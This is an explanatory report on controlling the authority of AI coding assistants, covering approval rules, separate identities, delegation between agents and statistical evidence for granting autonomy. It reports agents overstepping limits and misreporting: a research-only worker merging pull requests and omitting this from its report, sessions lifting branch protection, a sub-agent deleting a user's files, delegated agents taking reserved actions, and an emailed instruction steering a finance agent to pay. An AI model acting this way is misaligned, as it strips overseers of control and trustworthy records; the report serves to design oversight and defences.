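These figures show what each configuration makes possible, but not how often an agent would do these things or how much harm would follow. Every outcome has equal weight, whether it is reading a file or deploying software. The researchers also supplied the approvals themselves, and a careful user would refuse some of the 279 requests counted here as possible.

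A reviewer counts as a full participant even if it approves everything, so Gemini's high separation scores don't show whether its model reviewer is accurate. The researchers may also have missed some routes to an outcome. A missed route could make more outcomes possible or let a smaller group produce one, so such errors make a system look safer than it is. The results apply only to the versions Chen and colleagues examined.

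### Replication and separation

Adding an assistant can affect authority in two opposite ways, which Chen and colleagues call replication and separation. In replication, the new assistant can do alone what another could already do alone. For example, Ruth would replicate authority by buying a second database assistant with the same rights as the first. In separation, the new assistant must take part before the result can happen, as would be the case if Ruth required the review assistant to check every database script before Tomasz released it.

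Several products automatically give helper assistants the same authority as the main one. Codex can start extra assistants to share a job, and each eligible one inherits the main assistant's permissions and therefore its score, 0.764 in the approval modes and 1.000 with Full Access. OpenCode's Explore helper is meant for looking through code, but it scores 0.896, the same as the main agent. Gemini's Investigator is also meant for reading, and it scores at most 0.115 because its tools only let it read. Ruth would have to check a helper's tools to judge its authority, since she can learn little from its job title.

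A reported accident in July 2026 shows the danger of giving several agents the same authority. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the investor Matt Shumer asked Codex to do a cleanup task, and a review sub-agent deleted most of the files in his home directory, apparently after confusing it with another directory. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who found that such deletions happened most often when Codex had full access and ran without a sandbox or automatic review. A reviewer with read-only permission could have made the same mistake without deleting anything.

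Authority is also harder to take back once an agent has copied it to sub-agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that sub-agents may keep running after someone stops the agent that started them. It recommends passing the stop signal down to them and giving each a time limit.

Some assistants add both approval authority and the authority to act alone. In Codex's "Approve for me" mode, a model called Guardian replaces the user as reviewer. Codex needs Guardian's approval for 279 outcomes, but Guardian can also bring about 134 outcomes alone, 104 of which involve reading something. Ruth's review assistant needs to run code to test it, so she should give it a separate workspace containing only invented data.

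### A hidden route to the bookings

Ruth can apply the method with a short list and a spreadsheet. She should count people only as approvers, much as the study did with Codex's user. Ruth holds every key, so she would otherwise be a group of one for every outcome and would learn nothing about the assistants from the list.

Suppose the review assistant has earned the right to approve ordinary code. Ruth writes down eight outcomes and the group she expects for each, then traces every route she can find to each outcome.

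| Outcome | Group Ruth expects | Smallest groups she finds |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a help page from the company's notes | Documentation assistant | As expected |
| Publish a help page from a customer's message | Documentation assistant and Ines | As expected |
| Release a change to the calendar | Application assistant and review assistant | As expected |
| Release a change to payments | Application assistant and Tomasz | As expected |
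| Add a column to the live database | Database assistant and Tomasz | As expected |
| Erase live bookings | Database assistant and Tomasz, if he approves a script that deletes them | Also the application assistant and review assistant |
| Delete a backup | None | None |
| Change an approval rule | None | None |

Ruth had decided that only people could delete live data, and neither the application assistant nor the review assistant can connect to the live database. But learners cancel lessons, so the booking application itself has to be able to delete bookings.

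Suppose Tomasz asks for a calendar that no longer shows last year's lessons. The application assistant writes a nightly job that deletes old bookings, but gets the cut-off date wrong. The code is in the calendar folder, where the review assistant is allowed to approve changes, and it misses the mistake. The change goes live, and that night the application uses its own database access to delete this year's bookings.

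The summary measures barely reflect the problem. Six of the eight outcomes are reachable whether or not Ruth counts this route, so system authority is 0.75 either way. Authority separation also stays at 11/6, or about 1.83, because the new group is another pair. Ruth would notice the problem only from the principal authority of the two assistants in that pair, which doubles from 0.0625 to 0.125 for the review assistant and rises from 0.125 to 0.1875 for the application assistant. She should therefore read the groups themselves and mark every one that contains no person.

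The route doesn't exist while Tomasz approves every merge. It opens when Ruth lets the review assistant approve calendar code, even though that decision seems unrelated to deleting data. She should therefore repeat the exercise whenever she changes a right, adds an assistant or connects a new tool.

Chen and colleagues point out that a control changes authority only if it removes a route or adds a participant to the routes that remain. Ruth could add a participant by requiring Tomasz's approval for any code that deletes bookings, but that code could be in any folder and she might miss it. Removing the route is safer. The application could mark lessons as cancelled instead of deleting them, and Ruth could then remove its permission to delete.

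It could still overwrite bookings, which would do the same damage. The database should also keep the old version of every changed booking where the application can't alter it. A bad calendar job might still hide this year's lessons for a morning, but Tomasz could then restore them.

### Requests passed from one assistant to another

AuthorityLens can also miss the assistant that started a chain of events. It usually counts a request to another agent as preparation, so the requesting agent gets no score. Under this scoring, Anthropic's incident-response agent would have had no authority over deployment, even if the other agent had deployed the fix at its request.

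This matters because the confused deputy problem starts with a request. The name comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler had permission to write there, so it overwrote the billing information.

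Hardy traces the accident to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user and its own permission, and no way to indicate which it was using for which file. Its code had been correct until somebody added the permission. Hardy's solution is to have the user pass along the right to write to one particular file with the request. A user without the right to write to the billing file could not have passed that right on.

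AI agents can repeat this accident with ordinary text. Surapani and colleagues describe an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request for payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent but leaves out that the user wanted only a summary. The finance agent has valid access to the payment system and pays. The payment system can check who is calling, but it can't detect that the instruction came from a stranger's email. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them.

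Agents can lose track of a user's limits when they delegate work, even without an attack. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 600 harmless office tasks in which the user had reserved some actions for later approval. An agent might have to draft a referral letter without faxing it, for instance, although it could see the fax tool. Averaged over five models, a single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, and agents working as equals did so in 0.7%.

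The rate was 11.7% when supervisor agents split up the work and delegated it. It rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three. When the user's limit was lost, this happened at the first handover more than 70% of the time, when the lead agent restated the task. However, teams with supervisors completed more tasks, 97.1% compared with about 86% for the other arrangements.

Teams with supervisors took reserved actions in 1.0% of tasks when every agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, about 9% when every agent ran on the weaker GPT-5.4 Nano, and 24.9% when Sol supervised Nano workers. Sol often dropped the user's limit when it restated a task, and Nano workers acted on the omission much more often than Sol workers did. A company might choose this mixture to save money, and testing each model separately would not have revealed the risk.

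Xu and colleagues then compared two remedies. In one, a separate component turned the user's original request into rules and checked every action against them. This reduced reserved actions for every model and lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points overall. In the other, each agent passed the rules on to the next and could only keep them or make them stricter. This stopped all the reserved actions but also blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the work required, because agents tightened the rules too far.

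This result complicates the common advice to narrow authority at every handover, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* repeats. Xu and colleagues had the delegating agents set the narrower limits, so the advice may still be sound if a person or a fixed program sets them. Their tasks were also artificial office jobs and included no software development.

The system that carries out an action can check the approval itself, whatever the assistant believes about the request. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models invalid approvals for actions such as payments. Nemotron still requested the protected action in 52.1% of trials, and Llama did so in 54.2%. The payment tool checked each approval against fixed rules and blocked all of the requests. Because the tool was built to block them, the models' request rates are the more informative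 result.

Such a check shows that the right people approved a claim, but the claim may still be false. Zhu and colleagues therefore count how many approvers would have to be compromised for a false claim to pass. The count is one if a single approval is enough, and two if the rule requires any two of three people to approve.

Ruth has no supervisor agent, and she can avoid most of these handover problems by not adding one. Each assistant should receive Tomasz's original request word for word, and should treat messages from other assistants as information, not as permission to act. If the documentation assistant reports that an old account should be removed, the database assistant can prepare a proposal, and the release system should look for Tomasz's approval in its own records before it runs anything. That check fails if an assistant can use Tomasz's account, because the assistant could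 then record the approval itself.

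## What happens when assistants use people's accounts?

An assistant that works through a person's account has that person's authority, and the records attribute everything it does to that person. A change can then satisfy a rule requiring a second person's approval, even though nobody can tell afterwards whether a second person looked at it.

Assistants used people's accounts at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software reads borrowers' confidential financial documents for credit funds. Its technical lead, Adam Manji, studied the company's records from its first twelve weeks of development. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) reports that all 263 changes to the main branch in the last two of those weeks passed the company's approval rule, but for 71 of them the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account.

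### One account for many agents

The engineering team was Manji and two software engineers. Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code in parallel, each with its own written brief, in four roles. An orchestrator kept track of the work, briefed other sessions and ran the merges. A project-management session did a first review of the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals. Lane sessions each owned one area, such as a feature or a data task. Workers were helpers that another session started for a single step.

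None of these agents had its own GitHub account. The engineers' agents used the engineers' accounts, and Manji's sessions all used Manji's login, which could open, approve and merge pull requests and change the branch protection rules. Each of Manji's sessions therefore had the same five powers as Ruth's shared key.

Bashi AI was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an independent auditor examines a company's controls over its customers' data. One of the criteria, CC8.1, is that the company authorises, tests, approves and implements changes in a controlled way. Bashi AI chose to offer a second person's review of every change as its evidence, though CC8.1 doesn't require this. Its rule allowed a change into the main branch or the live product only through a pull request that another account had approved and that had passed a required check.

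### Rechecking every merge

The study covers all 786 pull requests that the team merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji matched GitHub's records of approvals and merges with the commands in about 2,240 saved session files, then checked 30 of the matches by hand and found one error. Claude Code's transcripts go back only to 14 September because it deletes them after about 30 days.

To find out which merges had met the rule's two conditions, Manji defined a "core gate property" and tested each pull request for it:

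1. Identify the last commit in the pull request, which is the exact version that someone merged.
2. Look for an approval of that commit, from an account other than the author's, that came before the merge. Ignore any approval that GitHub has cancelled or that the reviewer has replaced with a later review.
3. Find the latest run of the required check on that commit that started before the merge. It must also have finished, successfully, before the merge.
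4. Count the merge as passing only if it meets the conditions in steps 2 and 3.

GitHub enforces the same conditions on a protected branch, but the test also finds merges that went through while protection was off and merges into branches that were never protected. The table leaves out 63 pull requests from a bot that updates outside code.

| Period and destination | Merges | Valid approval of the merged version | Required check passed first | Both |
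|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up, to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October: main branch | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |
| Enforced, from 3 October: other branches | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

During set-up, administrators could merge without an approval and usually did. In the transition week, the team worked under the approval rule but suspended it for individual merges, mostly during urgent security work. From 3 October the rule stayed on, and every merge into the main branch complied with it.

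### Who approved the 71 merges?

Of those 263 merges, 192 had an approval from an engineer's account. The other 71 had a valid approval only from Manji's account, and the transcripts show that agent sessions submitted all of those approvals. In 57 of the 71, the engineer's pull request also had a marker showing that an agent had worked on it. GitHub's record of those 57 merges shows one person approving another's work, although an agent had helped build each change and another agent had submitted the approval.

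Manji made some of the 71 decisions personally and had a session pass them on, but left others to sessions instructed to look hard for faults. Both kinds look the same on GitHub, and Manji kept no separate note of which was which, so nobody can now work out how many of the 71 a person decided.

The other 192 merges may not have had a thorough human review either. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews, while the engineer checked the findings and decided what to post. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines, so nobody could check how the engineers reached their approvals. The number of merges that no person examined could therefore be higher or lower than 71.

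*Collaborator or Assistant?* found the same gap in logs from public repositories, though an agent's identity is often visible there. Manji estimates that agents were involved in 657 of the 786 pull requests at Bashi AI, but only 229 carried an explicit agent marker. Only some sessions added markers, so Ruth shouldn't rely on assistants to label their own work.

Users remain responsible for a decision even when no record shows who made it. Farrag and Saber compared the documentation of four coding tools with the terms that govern them. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, while its documentation says the product does this evaluation itself and records the result as an approval. In the documents they collected, Farrag and Saber found no record that would show a user had done the required evaluation. GitHub's audit log, for example, records that someone submitted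 a review but not whether the review approved the change.

A change can also be merged without meeting a reviewer's conditions. On 16 October an engineer approved two pull requests on condition that someone fixed a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged through Manji's account without the fix. A reviewer who has a condition should request changes instead of approving, because a condition in a comment doesn't block the merge.

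Bashi AI is a single company, and its enforced period lasted two weeks. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, and wrote the paper with Claude's help. The count of 71 comes from GitHub's records and the transcripts, so it depends little on anyone's memory, but it doesn't measure how common the problem is elsewhere. The evidence about how people reviewed changes is weaker because it comes from two engineers answering their own manager's questions. Both said review mattered most when they tested a change against something outside it. One had found a test that failed in three of five local runs, although the required check had passed.

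### Written instructions and enforced limits

On 19 August, a worker that had been assigned research and explicitly told to take no action merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. The worker didn't mention this in its report, so the team learned of it from a routine query.

Bashi AI responded to such incidents by writing corrections into files for later sessions to read. It accumulated 45 corrections between 21 September and 8 October. Three were backed by a technical mechanism, seven were partly backed by one, and 35 were text only. These counts are approximate because a model helped sort the corrections and no second person checked the result. A text-only correction has no effect on a session that never receives the file. Receiving an instruction doesn't guarantee that a session will follow it either, since the August worker had received its instruction and merged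 anyway.

Protecting the main branch stops a session from merging an unapproved change, but a session told to touch nothing can still merge an approved one. If the worker had used its own account with only read access, it could have done its research but not merged anything. Whelk's rule against agents merging changes also held only after Grazier changed the permissions.

Written rules are still useful. The small project agentteamland protects 12 repositories and also tells Claude how to prepare a change for review. According to its documentation, without the written rule, Claude tries to push directly, the server rejects the push, and a person has to sort out the problem each time. Without protection, a bad change reaches the main branch the first time Claude skips a step. Ruth should use instructions to make the assistants' work go smoothly, and permissions to prevent any action she couldn't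 accept.

### What the shared login allowed

Agents using Manji's login could both approve changes and alter the approval rule, and they did alter it. On 25 September, one session extended the rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session lifted it, and that session and its workers merged nine pull requests before restoring it. Four days later, a script suspended the approval requirement for ten seconds to merge one change. From 30 September, scripts repeatedly lifted enforcement for a merge and restored it immediately afterwards.

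These later suspensions took place under a recorded emergency change, so the agents weren't necessarily acting against anyone's wishes. But every change to the protection rules that Manji found in the transcripts came from an agent session. During the transition week, 17 merges into the main branch or the live product broke the company's rule. Thirteen received approval afterwards, and four never did.

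The method Ruth used to trace her hidden route to the bookings shows that each of Manji's sessions could merge an unreviewed change alone, by lifting the rule, merging, and restoring the rule. The transcripts show no further suspension of the approval or check requirement after 3 October, but the sessions could still suspend them.

With enforcement off, the team relied on its merge script to confirm that checks had passed. On 1 October the script read a summary of a pull request's checks instead of the result of the required check. It merged four changes, and the change log recorded all four as having passed. Three had failed, and the fourth had no run that started before the merge. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on the main branch, so the changes may have been sound. The team corrected the script to read the required check on the exact commit.

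Two weeks later, an agent reached the limit of what the rule covered. Agents had redesigned the product's screens in a stack of eight pull requests, each building on the one below, and an engineer had approved them all. The orchestrator then merged the upper seven one after another, each into the branch below it, in 58 seconds.

Each merge changed the next pull request in the chain. As a result, six of the seven were merged with approvals for an older version, before the required check had started on the new one. The checks started about 8 to 11 minutes after the merges, and all of them passed.

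The orchestrator hadn't broken the company's rule, which covered only the main branch and the live product. When the combined change of 1,325 lines was ready for the main branch, GitHub cancelled the old approval, the engineer approved the new version, and the check passed before the merge. Checking only the combined result is a reasonable design. But the history shows seven merges by Manji, six of them on outdated approvals. It also can't show whether the engineer studied the combined change as closely as the eight parts.

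Ruth should decide which branches her rule covers before an assistant finds one that it doesn't cover. The full rule should apply to her main branch because merging there releases the code. On other branches, the assistants can combine their work freely as long as a reviewer examines the final version.

### An identity for each assistant

Manji proposes giving each agent role its own identity, counting only people's approvals, and letting only people change the protection settings. Bashi AI had not tried any of these measures by the time of the study. Only one of the eight items on Manji's checklist was in place, the requirement that merge tools read the exact check. Agents were still using Manji's account three days after the study period ended. Bashi AI did test branch protection, which worked on the main branch while it stayed on.

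Other teams have tried separate identities. On GitHub, this usually means registering each assistant as a GitHub App, which has its own name and permissions. NHS Digital's *Acceptable use of GitHub PAT and Apps for authN and authZ* describes apps as separate entities. The small team dashecorp runs four agents and used to give each one an ordinary GitHub account with a long-lived access token. The tokens expired at bad times, each account cost a paid seat, and the team couldn't tell from the audit log which agent had done what. The team then switched to one app per agent, with short-lived tokens. The switch is a practical endorsement of apps, but the team doesn't report whether it prevented any mistakes.

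An app can also act on behalf of a person, but Ruth should avoid this for her assistants. GitHub explains that its logs then list the person as the actor and note that the access came through an app. An auditor who notices this will know that software was involved, but not who made the decision.

A company can go further and never give the agent credentials. ZenBusiness' *Toss the Keys & Don't Watch the Catch* describes an agent that approves and merges routine updates to third-party code overnight. The agent can use only a fixed list of tools, and a server adds the access token to each request after it leaves the agent's isolated workspace, so the agent can't copy the token or use it for anything not on the list.

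### Rules about whose approval counts

Separate identities alone wouldn't have changed the result at Bashi AI. On GitHub, the permission that lets an app open pull requests also lets it submit reviews, so two agents with different names could still approve each other's work. To prevent this, the rule that counts approvals has to exclude those given by agents.

One way to do this is with a code-owners file, which lists the people or teams responsible for particular files and folders. If the repository requires approval from code owners, a change to those files can't merge until an owner approves it. *Default Branch Should Limit Code Review to Code-Owners*, from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, recommends this requirement because otherwise any contributor with write access can approve changes. OpenSSF rates leaving the setting off as a low-severity problem, but it is probably more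 serious where several of those contributors are assistants.

The code-owners file is easy to get wrong. According to GitHub's *About code owners*, one owner's approval is enough, so an assistant listed on the same line as Tomasz could approve a change without him. If several lines match a file, only the last one applies, and if that line names no owner, anyone with write access can approve. GitHub also skips lines with invalid syntax and assigns no owner if the named account doesn't exist, so a typo in Tomasz's username could leave the payments folder without an owner. The code-owners file itself also needs an owner, or an assistant's approval could be enough to change it.

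Requiring approval from a named team is simpler. GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) describes a rule that requires a set number of approvals from particular teams for changes to chosen branches, files or folders. Charlie Labs, which sells a coding agent, recommends in its *Repo safety* documentation requiring one approval from a team of people. Agents can then propose and review changes, but a person has to approve them before they are merged.

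This suits Ruth's company at the start, while Tomasz approves every merge of application code. She can create a team of just herself and Tomasz and require its approval for everything. If the review assistant later earns approval authority, she can require the team's approval only for the sensitive code and settings that the assistant may not approve. Everywhere else, one approval from any account with the Write role would be enough, so she should give that role to few accounts.

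| Identity | Access to the code repository | Does its approval count? |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation assistant | Read; publishes help pages from a separate repository | No |
| Application assistant | Read; proposes changes from a fork | No |
| Database assistant | Read; proposes scripts from a fork | No |
| Review assistant | Read at first, Write if it earns approval authority | Not at first; later, only outside the team's files |
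| Ines | Read; approves help pages in their own repository | No |
| Tomasz | Write | Yes |
| Ruth | Admin | Yes |

The review assistant starts with Read access because Write would also let it push and merge. CodeCrew's *GitHub App for AI coding agents* describes a product that makes the same choice. The product creates an app for each agent role, and the reviewer app gets write access only if the user deliberately grants it.

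Write access also lets an assistant set the status of any check, but a GitHub administrator can name the only app whose result counts. Ruth should do this before she grants Write access, and require the latest version to be approved by someone other than the last person who pushed to it. The assistant then can't report a failed test as passed, or edit a change and supply the only approval itself.

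Before relying on these rules, she should try to bypass them. She could open a harmless pull request in the payments folder, have the review assistant approve it, and confirm that GitHub still blocks the merge.

### Approval policies kept in the repository

Some products put the approval rules in a file beside the code. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched a beta of Claude Ship, a set of agents for handling pull requests, in late November 2026. It includes Claude Approvals, which reads a policy file that sets how many people must approve changes to each path and where Claude may approve.

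Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* lists several ways a change can merge when only its author has looked at it. The author can count as one of the required people, so a policy that requires one person may be met by the author alone. Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed, unless the policy makes Claude's approval depend on a code review. The approval check blocks a merge only if the team has made it required on GitHub.

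Once a company meets the product's other requirements, anyone who can merge a policy file into the default branch can turn on Claude Approvals. Permission to merge that file is therefore a form of administrative authority. By contrast, GitHub leaves Copilot's approvals off until an administrator allows them.

In *Claude Approvals*, Mawer (2026) supports the idea but criticises the permissive starter policy because it leaves the files that steer agents unguarded. An assistant that could change those files could rewrite the instructions that other assistants follow, so Ruth should put the files under her team's rule as well. Mawer also recommends that a model's judgement of how risky a change is should only add reviewers. A mistaken judgement would then waste some of Tomasz's time but couldn't remove him from a change he needed to see.

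### A record that assistants can't write

Tomasz's approval still proves nothing if an assistant can give it for him. That may be possible when the assistants run on his laptop while he is signed in to GitHub's command-line tool. The assistants should run under a separate user account or on another machine, and he should approve through a login they can't reach.

Manji suggests adding the session's identifier to every review and merge. This would help Ruth identify which session took an action, but an assistant can write a false identifier, so it has to accompany an identity that GitHub has verified. Ruth and Tomasz should also write down what Tomasz's approval means for each lane. At Bashi AI, one engineer's approval meant that the engineer had checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, not that the engineer had read every line.

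Auditors and customers may rely on these records. Microsoft's *Branch protections rules and review requirements* describes reviews as part of an audit trail showing that someone evaluated and approved each change according to policy. At Bashi AI, 43 of the 71 merges had reached the live product by the end of the study. Manji expects an auditor to read the approvals as the technical lead's own, and plans to disclose in the company's system description that agents submitted them. No auditor has yet assessed the evidence. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a question on a compliance software forum, a practitioner asks whether anyone has passed an audit with only AI approvals and what evidence the auditor required.

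For every release, Ruth should be able to show who approved it, which version they approved, whether the required check passed first, and whether anything bypassed the rule. GitHub's records show the first three if each assistant has its own identity. Bypasses are harder to show because the branch-protection settings list only the current rules. She should log every change to those settings, including emergency changes, with the time, the reason and the person responsible, since an auditor will treat a late approval under a recorded emergency procedure differently from a missing one.

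She could also run Manji's four-step test every week and report the results by branch. This would take little work, since covering all 786 pull requests took about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub. The results and the log should be stored where the assistants can't edit them. Agents helped to write Bashi AI's change log, which recorded the four merges of 1 October as having passed.

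## How much evidence justifies more authority?

Ruth can use these records to decide whether an assistant has earned more authority. She needs enough tasks from the same lane to rule out a fault rate she couldn't accept, and whoever checked them must have been able to spot the faults. The booking company could collect this evidence in about ten weeks for ordinary application code, but would need centuries for changes to the live database.

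### What a clean record proves

Suppose an assistant completes n independent tasks and nobody finds a fault. If each task had a chance p of containing one, the chance of this clean run would be (1 − p)ⁿ. A high fault rate makes a long clean run unlikely, so Ruth can rule out any rate that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The highest rate she can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives:

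**p ≈ 3/n**

If an assistant completes n tasks without a fault, we can say with 95% confidence that its fault rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So 300 clean tasks put the fault rate below 1%, and 3,000 put it below 0.1%. One fault raises the 3 to about 4.7 and two raise it to about 6.3, so with two faults in 300 tasks, the rate could be as high as 2.1%.

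A team that makes ten database changes a month would take 25 years to reach 3,000. The booking company makes only about fifty a year, so it would take 60 years. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* concludes that when failures are rare and serious, a team's own record may never justify wider autonomy for an action, even if every outcome so far has been good.

Medical researchers use the same formula for side effects that never appeared in a trial. When a trial finds no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. Thoroughness matters here too. If Tomasz's review catches 60% of faults, a clean record bounds only the rate of faults he would catch. The bound on all faults after 300 clean tasks is then 3/(0.6 × 300), or about 1.7%, and Ruth would need 500 clean tasks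 to support a bound of 1%.

### How many tasks are enough?

The answer depends on what a fault costs. Under the earlier rule, a review is worth having when p × d × L > c, where d is the share of faults it catches, L the loss from a fault and c the cost of the review. A clean record of n tasks puts p × d, the rate of faults Tomasz would find, below about 3/n. His review therefore stops paying for itself once 3L/n is less than c, which means:

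**n > 3L/c**

| Lane | L | c | Clean tasks needed | Time at the company's current volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help pages from the company's notes | $50 | $5 | 30 | 2 days |
| Ordinary application code | $500 | $5 | 300 | 1 month |
| Login, payments, personal data | $9,000 | $5 | 5,400 | 7 years |
| Live database | $100,000 | $15 | 20,000 | 400 years |

The catch rate d cancels out of the formula because a reviewer who misses more faults weakens the record and lowers the value of the review by the same proportion. This makes the formula easy to misuse. If Tomasz approved 300 merges unread, he would find no faults, and Ruth could correctly conclude that his reviews were a waste of money, but she would have no evidence that the assistant was reliable. She has to measure d separately before she treats a clean record as a reason for promotion (giving an assistant a wider set of rights in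 one lane).

### Why lanes can't lend each other their records

Suppose an assistant has made 280 help-page edits and 20 database changes, all without a fault. The combined record of 300 suggests a fault rate below 1%. But the 20 database changes alone can't rule out a 14% fault rate for database work, and the help-page edits aren't evidence about that rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug-safety staff can apply the 3/n rule separately to each age group or sex for a similar reason.

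*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives a similar example from running servers. Hundreds of clean restarts are no evidence that an agent can safely replace the passwords programs use to reach one another, a job that can lock everyone out. Even within one subject, Shajari distinguishes analysing a problem from acting on it, and warns that sandbox evidence applies only to the sandbox unless someone has explained why it should transfer. The database assistant's record on the test copy is therefore a reason to let it prepare scripts for the live database, but not run them.

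Agents' merge rates differ between kinds of work. The widest gap in *Comparing AI Coding Agents* was between routine chores, at 84.0%, and changes meant to make software faster, at 55.4%. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found a similar pattern. Merge rates are only a rough measure of correctness, but if an assistant's record combined these kinds of work, it would mostly reflect how much of each the assistant had been given.

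Some evidence from one setting can count toward another if people state and defend an assumption about how the two are related. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much a self-driving car's record in one setting adds to confidence in its safety in another. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, confidence was 0.844. Adding 1,000 from the old setting raised it to about 0.899, and the gain was levelling off. Evidence from the new setting raised confidence far more. Ruth has no such model of her lanes, so she should keep a separate count for each.

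### Easy tasks, repeated tasks and tired reviewers

A record can look impressive because the work was easy. Rewind, which backs up other companies' data, lets an AI reviewer approve low-risk pull requests. *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) reports that about 40% of pull requests qualified in the first two weeks. North expects the share to fall, because many that qualified were one-line updates that moved a service to the newest version of an internal library. Each release produced dozens of these updates, and the library's own tests had already covered the real change.

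Batch updates break the assumption that tasks are independent. If the documentation assistant makes the same edit on ten pages, either all ten are right or all ten are wrong. Three hundred edits in thirty such batches provide only about as much evidence as thirty independent tasks, so the fault rate could be as high as 10% instead of 1%.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Luong Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes an agent at a bank in Vietnam that checked new customers against lists of suspected criminals. During a trial, it handled 27 customers correctly but missed two matches on a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty setting had removed the accents from Vietnamese names. That fault would have repeated, yet more customers without accented names would have added correct results to the record without testing the setting. For each lane, Ruth should list the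 kinds of task that matter and check that the record includes each one.

She also has to count everything the assistant attempted. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a record of only executed actions leaves out proposals that people rejected or abandoned, which are often the bad ones. It also distinguishes all approvals from approvals without changes. If Tomasz approves every database script after correcting which records it affects, the approval rate is 100%, but the assistant working alone would have damaged data every time.

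A clean record may also mean that the reviewer is missing faults. In visual search experiments, people miss more targets when targets are rare, an effect closely related to the complacency discussed earlier. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites a study in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Pooling several people's answers doesn't always help. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), where 10% of the items were targets, individuals missed more than half of them, and their combined answers missed even more. Searching images isn't the same as reading code, but if Tomasz's catch rate fell from 60% to 20%, 300 clean merges would support an upper bound of 5% on the fault rate instead of 1.7%.

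Public code repositories give some reason to worry that people are reviewing code less carefully. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations involved in AI. By June 2026, AI-assisted pull requests were getting 36% as many comments per thousand lines from human reviewers as pull requests had in early 2024. Pull requests without detectable AI use were getting 46% as many. Better code would also need fewer comments, and these counts can't separate the two explanations.

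### The Digital Apprentice rule

A few proposals specify the evidence an assistant needs to be promoted. *Soei* (2026) sets five levels of autonomy for coding agents and requires separate evidence at each level for each class of task. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives the most precise rule. It divides an assistant's work into skills and assigns the assistant one of four tiers in each. The assistant first observes, then writes drafts in isolation, then prepares work that a person approves, and finally acts alone under monitoring.

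The rule uses the correction rate, the share of outputs that a reviewer had to change. It groups outputs into consecutive windows of equal size. After the drafting stage begins, an assistant moves up a tier only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The correction rate in the latest window is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- The latest rate is also at or below a fixed limit.
- If the team has a tested way to score quality, enough of the latest outputs score above a set threshold.
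- A person authorises the promotion and the system records it.

Suppose Ruth uses windows of 50 help-page drafts, and Ines corrects 6, 4, 3 and 2 drafts in four successive windows, which gives correction rates of 12%, 8%, 6% and 4%. The assistant passes the test for improvement because the latest rate is lower than the first. Weber and Taneja let the user set the limit on the correction rate. If Ruth sets it at 5%, the assistant passes that test too. If she also requires 45 of the latest 50 drafts to reach the quality threshold and 47 do, the assistant needs only her authorisation.

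This evidence is weaker than it looks. Two corrections in 50 drafts are compatible, at the same 95% confidence as before, with a true correction rate of about 12%, which was the rate in the first window and which Ruth presumably thought too high. An assistant that never improves can also pass by luck. If its true rate stayed at 8%, it would have roughly a one-in-five chance of meeting both correction-rate conditions at any given check. If Ruth checked after every window, she would probably promote it eventually.

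The rule also blocks an assistant that never needs correction. Its rate would be zero now and zero three windows earlier, so it would never pass the test for improvement. Ruth can fix both problems by requiring only that the rate hasn't risen, and by applying the limit to the upper bound instead of the observed rate. Before the trial starts, she should also decide how many tasks to count, so that she can't wait for a lucky window.

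Weber and Taneja recognise that a low correction rate can come from a reviewer who has stopped checking, and recommend planting errors from time to time. Their pilot can't show whether the promotion rule picks the right assistants, because no assistant moved up a tier. In the pilot, one model wrote answers to 40 to 60 prompts per condition and another model scored them. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system learned a professional's methods, fell to 0.930 when the topics changed, and returned to 0.957 after the system switched technique.

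### Trials that don't put customers at risk

In shadow mode, an assistant's decisions have no effect, but a team records them and compares them with people's. Ruth can use it to test the review assistant on real merges while Tomasz still approves every one.

Rewind ran its AI reviewer this way for a week, across more than 400 repositories. It required 90% agreement with people before the reviewer's approvals could count. Over that week and the first live week, people agreed with about 99% of the approvals they also reviewed. North calls these early results directional.

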